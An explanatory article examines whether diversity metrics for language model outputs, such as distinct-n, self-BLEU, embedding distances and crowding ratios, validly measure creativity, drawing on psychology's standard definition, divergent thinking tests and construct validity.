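# What diversity metrics for language model outputs measure about creativity

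## Creativity, divergent thinking and construct validity

A language model given the same prompt twice will usually write two different replies, though how different depends a good deal on the model. Researchers measure this difference with diversity metrics, which are formulas that score how much the outputs in a response set (several outputs for the same prompt) differ. Some formulas count repeated words and phrases, and others compare meanings. Researchers often treat the score as evidence about creativity, reasoning that a model is uncreative if its outputs vary little.

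*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) compared a base Llama 2 model with a version that Meta had trained further to be a polite assistant. Each model repeatedly continued the words "Grace Hopper was". The assistant's sentences about Hopper, a pioneer of computer programming, clustered more tightly, and the paper treated this as evidence for the hypothesis that such training "constrains the creative capabilities of language models". Both models got their facts right, and it isn't obvious how much room a factual sentence about Hopper leaves for creativity.

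Researchers have continued to link variety with creativity since those models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, begin by saying that models struggle to write "diverse, human-like creative content", a phrase that groups the three qualities together. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) measures what it calls divergent creativity with semantic entropy, a score for how widely a set of responses varies in meaning, and checks separately whether the outputs do the task. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) is more cautious, acknowledging that its diversity and novelty metrics are "heuristic proxies for creativity" and that a better score need not mean people would find the output more creative.

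A diversity metric can be a good proxy for creativity, but how good depends on what creativity is, and psychologists have been arguing about that since about 1950.

### The standard definition

Most psychologists who study creativity define a creative idea as one that is both original and appropriate. "Original" means uncommon or unexpected, and "appropriate" means that the idea makes sense, works or fits its purpose. Some writers prefer "effective" or "useful" to "appropriate". The definition goes back at least to Morris Stein in 1953, and Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger established its name in a 2012 article, "The Standard Definition of Creativity".

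The standard definition of creativity requires both originality and effectiveness, so a high score on one shouldn't make up for the absence of the other. Averaging the two scores allows this. If each is scored from 0 to 1, nonsense with 1 for originality and 0 for effectiveness averages 0.5. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose a weighted geometric mean instead. With originality *o*, effectiveness *e* and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, that is *o*^*w* × *e*^(1−*w*), which is zero if either score is zero. It also lowers the score of lopsided ideas. An idea with 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for effectiveness averages 0.5, but its geometric mean at equal weights is 0.3.

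Suppose someone asks a model four times for a new cure for hiccups. It suggests holding your breath, getting a friend to startle you, drinking from the far side of the glass, and swallowing a spoonful of sugar. Almost any diversity metric will give these answers a high score, because they share few words and describe four different acts. But none of them is original, since all four are old household remedies. The score also doesn't measure whether any of them stops hiccups. A second model that gave the same new and effective cure four times would get the lowest possible diversity score.

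Variety is a property of a set of answers, while originality and appropriateness are properties of each answer. Originality is judged against what other people come up with, and appropriateness against what the task needs. Random output can therefore be varied without being appropriate. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) warns that a metric for novelty alone "risks conflating randomness with creativity", and the same worry applies to a metric for variety alone. In some tasks, variety means error. If a model gives several different answers to a question with one correct answer, such as the capital of France, at most one of them is right. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that researchers welcome variation as creativity when a model brainstorms and condemn it as hallucination when a model answers a factual question.

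### Divergent thinking and the brick

The link between variety and creativity comes largely from the American psychologist J. P. Guilford. In his 1950 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, he urged his colleagues to study creative people's ability to produce many, diverse and original ideas. He later drew up a 120-cell grid of intellectual abilities by crossing five mental operations with four kinds of content and six kinds of product.

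Divergent thinking, or "divergent production" in the grid, is one of the five operations. In *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966*, Guilford and Hoepfner (1966) define it as generating information from given information, with an emphasis on "variety and quantity of output from the same source". Convergent production aims instead at the one right answer or the conventionally best one. The definition of divergent production includes variety but not creativity, which they bring in a sentence later by claiming that this operation is the one most clearly involved in "aptitudes of creative potential". That claim is limited to potential, and later writers have sometimes made stronger ones.

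The best-known test of divergent thinking is the Alternative Uses Task. In the version now sold, Mind Garden's *Alternate Uses*, each item names a familiar object and its ordinary use, such as "brick (used for building)", and the person lists up to six other uses. A use counts only if it is possible for the object, differs from the stated use and is not too vague. Researchers often run a looser version without the limit. *The rhythmic mind*, a study of music and creativity, gave people three minutes to type as many creative and unusual uses for a brick as they could.

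Divergent thinking tests usually give four scores, which can all be illustrated with one invented answer sheet. Suppose a woman writes seven uses. The scorer strikes out "build a wall" because it is the ordinary use and "all sorts of jobs" because it is too vague, which leaves five.

| Use for a brick | Category | Share of all test-takers who gave it | Originality points | Details added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
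| Paperweight | weight | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Bookend | weight | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| Doorstop to prevent a door slamming shut in a strong wind | weight | 40% | 0 | 2 |
| Something to throw | missile | 4% | 1 | 0 |
| Grind it up for red pigment | raw material | 1% | 2 | 0 |

Her ideational fluency, the number of acceptable ideas, is 5. Her flexibility, the number of categories her ideas fall into, is 3. Guilford and Hoepfner instead counted flexibility as the number of times a person shifts category from one response to the next, which depends on the order of the responses. By that count she scores 2, but she would have scored 4 if she had alternated the three weights with her other two ideas.

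Her originality points follow the rule in *The rhythmic mind*, which awards no points for a use that more than 5% of the sample gave, one point for 2–5%, and two points for anything rarer. They add up to 3. Because the points are summed, a longer list tends to earn more of them, which is one source of a long dispute over how to score these tests. Other researchers have people judge originality instead; the two coders in *Characterizing Creative Thinking and Creative Achievements* rated every idea from 1 to 5. Elaboration is the amount of detail. The doorstop example comes from *The Effect of Dopaminergic Replacement Therapy on Creative Thinking and Insight Problem-Solving*, a study of Parkinson's patients. Its scorers gave "a doorstop" no points for elaboration and gave two points to the version with the slamming door and the strong wind.

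Of these four scores, flexibility is the closest to a diversity metric for language models. Ideational fluency has no real counterpart when the researcher decides how many outputs to collect. Scoring originality requires other people's answers for comparison, which a response set from one model doesn't contain. In the human test, the scorer also threw out two of the seven uses before counting. A diversity metric applied directly to a model's outputs would have kept both, and "all sorts of jobs" might even have raised the score.

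### What it takes to measure creativity

If a woman thinks of five uses for a brick, the count is clear, but whether it measures her creativity is open to dispute. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave psychologists terms for discussing this problem. They use "construct" to mean an attribute that researchers postulate in people and expect to show up in test performance, such as proneness to anxiety. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the attribute that its users take it to measure.

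Their example is a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) That is enough if the test is only used to predict sweating. Claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. If so, a threat to the students' money should give different results, and researchers should test this. Similarly, a diversity score may accurately measure how far twenty outputs differ in their wording, but calling it a measure of creativity needs further justification.

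The defence Cronbach and Meehl proposed is a web of predictions, which they called a nomological network, about what the attribute should correlate with, what it should be unrelated to, and what should raise or lower it. They added that people must accept roughly the same network, or evidence that convinces one of them will not convince another. This causes a lot of difficulty in this field, because a reader who thinks that creativity includes appropriateness has no reason to accept a validation by someone who equates it with variety.

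Convergent validity, one of three common kinds of evidence, is agreement with other measures of the same attribute. If the brick test measures creativity, people who do well on it should also tend to write stories that judges find creative. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, insisted that the other measure be as different in method as possible. Agreement between a brick test and a newspaper test, which use the same method, is mostly evidence of reliability. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* checks semantic entropy against both human annotations and older diversity measures. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the human annotations ought to carry more weight, because two formulas that run on the same outputs share much of their method.

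A test has discriminant validity if it does not correlate too highly with measures of attributes it is supposed to differ from. Campbell and Fiske wanted researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods so that failures of this kind would show. Suppose the brick test correlates .30 with teachers' ratings of the same pupils' creativity, but .45 with a written vocabulary test. The .30 might look encouraging by itself, but the higher correlation with vocabulary suggests either that the brick test largely measures verbal ability or that scores on both tests depend on how quickly pupils can write. Diversity scores for sets of model responses may similarly reflect length, which *One Model, Many Modes* names as a possible confound in its own scores.

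Cronbach and Meehl showed how to estimate how much of the variation in a creativity test's scores reflects creativity. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and the test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of its reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates .60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity. This puts that share between 36% and 84%. The range is wide, but it is more useful than a verdict that the test "is valid", which they thought researchers should stop looking for.

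A test has criterion validity if it predicts the outcome that matters. To check this for the brick test, researchers could give it to ten-year-olds and find out thirty years later who had written novels or filed patents, or they could give it to working novelists and inventors now. For creativity, the hard part is choosing the outcome. Treffinger, Renzulli and Feldhusen (1971), in *Problems in the Assessment of Creative Thinking*, reviewed the candidates and found none of them very satisfactory. When researchers asked teachers to name their most creative pupils, the teachers usually named the ones with the highest marks or IQs. Finished works such as inventions and paintings seemed more promising, but measurements of them were unreliable. Treffinger and his colleagues guessed that divergent thinking "may be a necessary, although not a sufficient, component" of creative problem-solving, and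 they listed telling sensible responses from bizarre ones among the unsolved problems.

This advice is old, but psychologists, like people who study language models, have not followed it especially well. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers do the work Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Where a model's variety comes from

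A person who lists five uses for a brick remembers the earlier ones while thinking of the next. When a language model answers the same prompt in five separate conversations, it generates each answer without access to the others. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software randomly draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the output ends. One unusual draw near the beginning can make the rest of the output completely different.

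Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature *T*, the software in effect raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that after "Use the brick as a" the model gives "doorstop" 60%, "paperweight" 30% and "planter" 10%. At *T* = 1 these stay as they are. At *T* = 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and as *T* approaches zero the model writes "doorstop" every time. At *T* = 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. Anybody can thus make a model's outputs more varied by changing one number, without the model learning anything. A diversity score therefore always describes a model together with a prompt and its sampling settings.

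Training changes the probabilities themselves. A base model has only been trained to predict the next token in a huge amount of raw text. If asked for a use for a brick, it may well produce more quiz questions, since a page containing that question might continue that way. Post-training uses example answers, human preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant that answers the question. Studies that compare the two often report that the assistant's answers vary less. Some of that narrowing is deliberate. Dhingra gives the example of a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain, where the answers should always include the same medical facts and dosage warnings but offer a broad range of treatments.

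## Variety within one text, across samples and across authors

When researchers report that post-training made a model "less diverse", they usually mean that its repeated answers to one prompt became more alike. Others use "diversity" for the range of vocabulary in a single answer or for the differences between several models' answers, and one of these three quantities can increase while another decreases.

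### Three levels of diversity

Within-text diversity is variety among the words or sentences of a single output. Across-sample diversity is variety among one model's repeated responses to the same prompt, and across-author diversity is variety among different models' or people's responses to the same prompt. Suppose someone asks each of two models for three words, and does this twice. In each row of this invented table, only one kind of diversity is high.

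| High diversity | Model A, first reply | Model A, second reply | Model B, first reply | Model B, second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-text | salt, violin, tax | salt, violin, tax | salt, violin, tax | salt, violin, tax |
| Across-sample | salt, salt, salt | rain, rain, rain | rain, rain, rain | salt, salt, salt |
| Across-author | salt, salt, salt | salt, salt, salt | rain, rain, rain | rain, rain, rain |

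In the across-sample row, models A and B both write "salt" half the time and "rain" half the time, so switching between them adds no variety. Their first replies differ, however, and a researcher who took only one reply from each would wrongly conclude that the models differ. The researcher needs several replies from each model to see that they don't.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, illustrate the problem by comparing two forests that have the same fifty species. In one forest, every small plot contains all fifty. In the other, each plot contains a single species, but the species changes from plot to plot. A diversity score for the whole forest is the same for both, so ecologists split it into variety within plots and variety between them.

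Schaeffer and colleagues separate the variety within each model's outputs from the variety between models. They collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured how widely the embeddings spread. The total spread was 0.301, of which 0.144 was the average spread within a model and 0.157 came from differences between models. Across twelve topics, the share from differences between models ranged from 36% for travel to 52% for time. Some of this is probably due to format, since three of the Gemini models usually answered the time prompt with several metaphors to choose from, and the OpenAI models never did.

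### One excellent poem and a hundred dull ones

A model that returns the same excellent poem every time someone asks for one has zero across-sample diversity, but the poem may still be original and moving. Within-text diversity describes the poem itself, though a good poem may not have much of it. In Dylan Thomas's "Do not go gentle into that good night", for example, two refrains take up eight of the nineteen lines.

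It is harder to say whether the model is creative. Most readers would call a woman who had written one great poem creative, if limited. But she can't be tested the way the model is, because she would remember her first poem when asked for a second. To learn whether the model can write anything else, a researcher would have to show it the first poem and ask for a different one.

If a model writes a hundred different poems that are all dull, its across-sample diversity is high, but none of the poems is creative. Across-sample diversity can be evidence of a producer's range, but only if somebody also checks whether the outputs are good.

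If a hundred writers each ask the first model for a poem and publish it, a judge who reads one of the poems will admire it, but all hundred will be the same. Originality depends on what other people produce, so the other ninety-nine copies make each one less original. Across-author diversity can help measure this loss to the culture.

How much the culture loses depends on what the writers would have done without the model. The loss is large if they would have written a hundred good poems of their own, but if they would have written nothing, the culture has gained an excellent poem. If each writer had used a different model, and each model always produced one poem of its own, the collection would contain a hundred different poems even though every model had an across-sample diversity of zero.

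A milder version of this happened in an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser. According to *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), writers who had GPT-4's help produced more creative stories than people working alone, but their stories were more alike. Those writers all used the same model, so perhaps the similarity would disappear if they used different ones.

### Different models, similar answers

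Wenger and Kenett tested this by giving three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models released in 2024. In the Alternative Uses Task, participants listed uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. In Forward Flow, they started from a word such as "snow" and wrote a chain of up to twenty words, each prompted by the one before. In the Divergent Association Task, they listed ten nouns as unrelated to one another as possible. The main comparison used seven models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B, so that a shared developer could not explain the similarities.

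They scored each respondent's originality by distance in meaning. On the Divergent Association Task, this measures how far apart the ten nouns are, a kind of within-text diversity. For across-author diversity, they joined all of a respondent's answers to one item into a single string, computed its embedding, and measured its distance from every other respondent's. Two strings with the same embedding have a distance of 0, and larger distances mean less similar answers.

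| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' individual scores were close to people's, but on all three tests the models' answers were much more alike than people's were. On the Divergent Association Task, the average model chose nouns that were further apart in meaning than the average person's, yet different models chose more similar sets of nouns than different people did. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, mention a finding that "ocean" turned up in more than 90% of models' answers to this test. A model can score well with "ocean" if its other nine words are far from it, even if every other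 model also chooses "ocean".

Models might look alike because they phrase things alike, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the models' uses were about as short as people's. This hardly changed the result. When they kept only one-word uses, the distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. They treat this as confirmation, but the remaining gap is about half its former size. Phrasing may have contributed more than they suggest, although discarding longer uses also discards ideas. Their very small p-values deserve some caution too, because seven models make only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

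They also tried different system prompts, which are standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. In one prompt, they asked for bold and original answers and promised $200 for the highest score. This raised the distance between models on the Alternative Uses Task from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. In another, they told the models to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless". This also raised the distance, to 0.492, so an instruction can evidently make models differ more without asking for creativity.

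Wenger and Kenett later published a journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026). Dolan reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (2026) that they also raised the temperature, which made the answers more varied but soon produced gibberish that no longer did the task.

The pattern seems to hold for newer models too. Patel and colleagues gave the Alternative Uses Task to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On a set of ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. They took one answer per model per prompt and did not control for length, so changes in answer length might explain some of the decline.

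### The Artificial Hivemind

Those ordinary requests came from Jiang and colleagues, who collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots and chose 100 for testing. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at temperature 1, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. The researchers scored pairs of answers by the similarity of their embeddings, with a maximum score of 1.

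Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". The researchers then took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would have been one if the models' answers had been entirely distinct from each other's.

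These numbers are hard to judge without knowing what similarity to expect. Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answer different questions, and they accept that this is only a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore examined pairs of answers from the same study that gave different ideas in reply to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the ideas were sorted, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Among all same-prompt pairs, 61% scored above 0.8 in a run that used settings meant to increase variety. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers share an idea, but the models do repeat themselves more than the different-idea pairs would predict.

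The count of eight models has a similar problem. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were completely interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of them. Eight is between 22 and the minimum of one, and nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people.

Similar outputs might reflect a prompt that most people would answer the same way, and checking this requires human answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked a sample of newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, as people have done since Heraclitus. If most people given the same prompt would also write about a river, the models have reproduced a human habit. The team tried to collect human answers online for three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of them and left them out.

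Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared models with people by using an existing collection of volunteers' answers. They gave 390 of its prompts, in 13 languages, to 23 models with downloadable weights, including versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Using different models instead of one therefore closed about half the gap between one model and a group of people. The researchers deliberately compared one model with several people, which may seem unfair, because most of us hear from many people and consult the same model.

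The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. When the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters, a comparison of overlapping strings of letters gave almost the same gap for repeated answers by one model. They did not report this check for answers by different models, so length might explain part of the smaller gap between 0.750 and 0.657. They also found that some very small models looked unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque because those models wrote incoherent strings of characters.

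### Measuring crowding against a human baseline

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, propose a formula that includes a human baseline. They ask whether many people's work will overlap more if they use the same model than if they work without it. A diversity score for the model alone is not enough to determine this, because people's work also overlaps without the model, and more so on some tasks than on others.

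They define crowding as the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between two outputs drawn at random. Call it *κ*<sub>H</sub> for people working without AI and *κ*<sub>A</sub> for a model given the same task. Excess crowding is the amount by which the model exceeds the people, or zero if it doesn't:

Δ = max(0, *κ*<sub>A</sub> − *κ*<sub>H</sub>)

They also compute a diversity ratio:

*ρ* = (1 − *κ*<sub>A</sub>) / (1 − *κ*<sub>H</sub>)

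A ratio of 1 or more means no excess crowding. If a model's crowding on a task is 0.8, the excess is 0 when people's crowding is also 0.8, and 0.5 when people's is 0.3.

The same calculation works for the imaginary poetry models. Suppose two poems have a similarity of 1 if they share a central idea and 0 if they don't, and that poems by two different people share one 10% of the time. The model with one excellent poem has a crowding of 1, so its excess is 0.9 and its ratio is 0. If the other model chooses evenly among a hundred dull poems, each with a different central idea, its crowding is 0.01, its excess is 0 and its ratio is 1.1, so it passes easily. Azad and Baten acknowledge that a model can do well on crowding at the expense of quality, and say that developers must evaluate both.

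The study tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, alternative uses and slogans for a smartphone, with 50 outputs per prompt. The human comparison set had 87 stories, uses from 109 people and slogans from 95 people. All nine combinations of model and task had ratios below 1. GPT-5.4 had the lowest ratio, 0.179 on slogans. Its excess crowding on that task was 0.331, which implies a crowding of about 0.93 for the model and 0.60 for people.

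The size of the deficit depends heavily on what counts as similar. On the alternative uses task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.309 when the researchers compared embeddings and 0.715 when they checked whether two answers named the same underlying use. The model repeated itself more than people did by both measures, but the gap was much smaller by the second.

Azad and Baten then estimate how much of the value of being distinctive each user loses as more people adopt a model. If *X* other people use it for the same task, they put the share lost at 1 − e<sup>−*X*Δ</sup>. For GPT-5.4's slogans, this comes to 28% with one other user and 96% with ten. The formula treats excess crowding, Δ, as roughly the chance that one more user's output will collide with yours. That makes sense if similarity means naming the same use. With embeddings, though, the slogans' Δ of 0.331 is a difference between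 two averages and doesn't mean that a third of slogans collide. The 96% is better read as an illustration of how overlap compounds than as a forecast.

The estimate also assumes that everyone draws from the same distribution. When the researchers gave the models a mixture of 32 personality profiles, GPT-5.4's ratio on slogans rose from 0.179 to about 0.93. Real users write different prompts, choose among the replies and edit what they keep. Azad and Baten say their method leaves out this choosing and editing, among other things. They present the method as a way to decide which models and settings are worth testing in an expensive experiment with people.

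Some evidence about what users go on to produce comes from science funding. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes an analysis of 5,700 confidential grant submissions and 131,000 funded awards in the United States between 2021 and 2025. The analysis linked the growing use of language models to more generic ideas that often replicated earlier projects. But applicants chose whether to use a model, so those who did may already have differed from the rest.

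## N-gram diversity and the difference between form and content

Two outputs can be similar in form (how they are worded) or in content (what they mean). The oldest diversity metrics for language models compare only form. They count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. "Prop open a door", for example, contains four 1-grams and three 2-grams: "prop open", "open a" and "a door".

These counts are quick to compute, and researchers still use them to score creative work. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) scores sets of research proposals partly by the share of their n-grams that are unique, giving rare words more weight. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for judging short Persian literary texts, counts the different content words in a text to estimate elaboration, or how detailed the text is. A list of unrelated nouns would score high on this measure, so *CLIN* also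 checks coherence separately.

### Distinct-n and self-BLEU

Distinct-n comes from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015). Chatbots at the time gave stock replies to almost anything. When the researchers trained one on film subtitles, four replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its output. To measure the problem, they pooled a model's replies, counted the different words or two-word runs, and divided by the total number of words. Most later papers divide by the total number of n-grams instead:

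distinct-*n* = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

A higher n-gram diversity score means less repetition. Of two invented sets of responses about what to do with a brick, the first has five ideas and the second has one idea in five phrasings.

| Five ideas | One idea, five phrasings |
|---|---|
| Prop up a shelf | Weigh down a letter |
| Warm up a bed | Hold down a page |
| Crush a large spider | Pin a document flat |
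| Draw on a pavement | Stop a memo fluttering |
| Smash a car window | Anchor a loose sheet |

Each set has 20 words, of which 15 are different, because "a" occurs five times and one other word occurs twice ("up" in the first set, "down" in the second). Distinct-1 is therefore 15/20, or 0.75, for both. Each set also has 15 two-word sequences, of which 14 are different, because one occurs twice ("up a" in the first set, "down a" in the second). Distinct-2 is therefore 14/15, or about 0.93, for both.

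Self-BLEU doesn't separate them either. BLEU is a score for machine translation that measures how many of a candidate's n-grams also occur in reference translations. *Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation* (2024) describes its three ingredients: a geometric mean over several n-gram lengths, a limit on the credit for repeating a word, and a penalty for very short candidates. If *p*<sub>*n*</sub> is the share of the candidate's n-grams that occur in the references, and *b* is the penalty (1 if the candidate is long enough), then

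BLEU-*N* = *b* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>1/*N*</sup>

In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) turned BLEU into a diversity metric called self-BLEU, which scores each of a model's outputs using the other outputs as references, then averages the scores. A high self-BLEU means low diversity. They wanted to detect models that had collapsed into producing one sentence or a few near-copies.

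"Prop up a shelf" shares two of its four words and one of its three two-word sequences with the rest of its set, so its BLEU-2 is the square root of 1/2 × 1/3, or 0.41. "Warm up a bed" also scores 0.41. The other three share no two-word sequence with the rest of the set and score zero, so the self-BLEU, which is the average of the five scores, is 0.16. The calculation for the second set is identical.

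Writing five paraphrases that share so few words takes some care, and ordinary ones would usually repeat more, so the example doesn't show how often the scores fail in practice. The 2015 paper does contain a hint that they can. On Twitter conversations, an older system based on machine translation had a distinct-2 of 0.351 and the paper's best new model had only 0.270, but human judges preferred the new model's replies.

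### Why longer texts look less diverse

The 2015 paper divided by the number of words to avoid favouring long replies, but this penalises them. If you roll a fair die 6 times, you will see about four different faces on average, so distinct-1 is about 0.67. After 60 rolls you will almost certainly have seen all six, so distinct-1 falls to 6/60, or 0.10, even though the die is no less varied. The same happens with text, because every extra word adds to the total but only a new one adds to the count of different words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out that psychologists who used the same ratio to study children's speech had already run into this problem.

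Liu and colleagues proposed expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD, which divides by the number of different words to expect at a given length. Suppose a text has *C* words, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of *V* equally likely words. The chance that a particular word never turns up is ((*V* − 1)/*V*)<sup>*C*</sup>, so the expected number of different words is *V* times one minus that. If the text actually contains *N* different words, then

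EAD = *N* / (*V* × [1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)<sup>*C*</sup>])

For the die, *V* is 6. The expected number of faces is 3.99 after 6 rolls and almost exactly 6 after 60, so the score stays around 1 however many times the die is rolled.

A few words, like "the" and "a", are far more common than others, but Liu and colleagues assume that the expected number of distinct words in real text is roughly proportional to the number expected if all words were equally likely. This assumption held up well on film subtitles and Reddit posts, where EAD stayed about level as texts got longer, but on Twitter EAD fell.

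The adjustment also barely changes the scores of small response sets. With the vocabulary of 30,522 that Liu and colleagues suggest, the expected number of different words in the 20-word brick sets is 19.99, so both sets still score 0.75. For a 2,000-word set, the expected number is 1,936, and the adjustment changes the score by about 3%. The change is large only for sets with tens of thousands of words. The adjustment roughly doubled the scores on one of their test sets, which had 5,800 replies of about nine words each.

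In a test of EAD, crowdworkers rated the output of ten dialogue systems. On everyday conversations, EAD had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, compared with 0.42 for distinct-1. On film subtitles, the correlations were closer, at 0.65 for EAD and 0.62 for distinct-1. But the workers were told to rate lexical diversity and to allow for length, which is what EAD is designed to do. EAD's correlation with their ratings is evidence that the length adjustment works as intended, but it provides little information about variety of content.

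A simpler remedy is to compare samples of equal size. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) draws ten samples of 20,000 tokens from each collection of conversations and averages their scores.

Length also affects the compression ratio, a newer metric that relies on ordinary file compression. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The researcher joins all the outputs into one file and computes

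compression ratio = original size / compressed size

A higher ratio means more repetition. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2025) computed it for 500 news articles and for summaries of them by six models from around 2023. The articles averaged 452 words and had a ratio of 2.62, while GPT-4's summaries averaged 55 words and had a ratio of 2.36, so the journalists looked more repetitive than the model. This difference came from length. When the researchers cut every text to the length of the shortest summary of the same article, the ratios became 2.27 for the journalists and 2.29 for GPT-4.

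### Tevet and Berant's temperature test

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, were the first to systematically test what diversity metrics respond to. They produced sets of responses while deliberately varying one property, then used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, to measure how closely each metric tracked that property.

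They first varied the temperature of two language models on three tasks: ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing the first three words of a line from a film. A fine-tuned model called MASS did the first two, and GPT-2 did the third. The models generated sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. For one story, in which a man sees a fire next door and calls the authorities, most of the endings at 0.25 were "It was a fire." At 1.1, one ending was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

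Distinct-n, averaged over runs of one to five words, had a correlation with temperature of 0.76 on stories, 0.89 on replies and 0.91 on the three-word prompts. When people rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5, their ratings had lower correlations with temperature, at 0.69, 0.81 and 0.79. Tevet and Berant inferred that temperature mostly makes superficial changes to the text, which distinct-n measures better than people do.

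Their follow-up weakens this inference a little. When people compared two sets directly instead of rating one at a time, the correlations for their judgments rose to between 0.87 and 0.89, about the same as distinct-n's, so some of the shortfall may have come from the difficulty of using a rating scale consistently.

Tests of later models give the inference some support. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, tested six models of around 7 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Raising the temperature made the vocabulary of the models' stories more varied but had no consistent effect on the range of meanings. But they took only one story per prompt, so they measured variety across prompts and not within a response set.

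### Same content in different words

The second test varied the diversity of content and aimed to keep form diverse in every set. Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt, as different as possible in content and structure. Each worker then chose one of the five and rephrased it five times, keeping the meaning. The original responses formed the high-diversity set for each prompt, and the rephrasings formed the low-diversity set. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one low-diversity set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", while the high-diversity set ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?"

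The main test used 200 sets per task, half of each kind. The researchers later collected about 2,000 per task by the same method and released them as a benchmark called McDiv. The table gives correlations with the high or low label. "Sentence embeddings" refers to distances between embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a 2019 model.

| Sets per task | Metric | Story endings | Replies | Three-word prompts |
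|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 200 | Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 200 | Human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 2,000 | Distinct-n | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2,000 | Sentence embeddings | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Distinct-n was much worse at detecting content than at detecting temperature, and human raters did best on all three tasks. Because the label has only two values, a metric without ties can't score above about 0.87, so the raters' 0.85 on stories was close to the maximum. A single cut-off on their ratings sorted 95% of the story sets correctly, compared with 77% for distinct-n and 50% for guessing.

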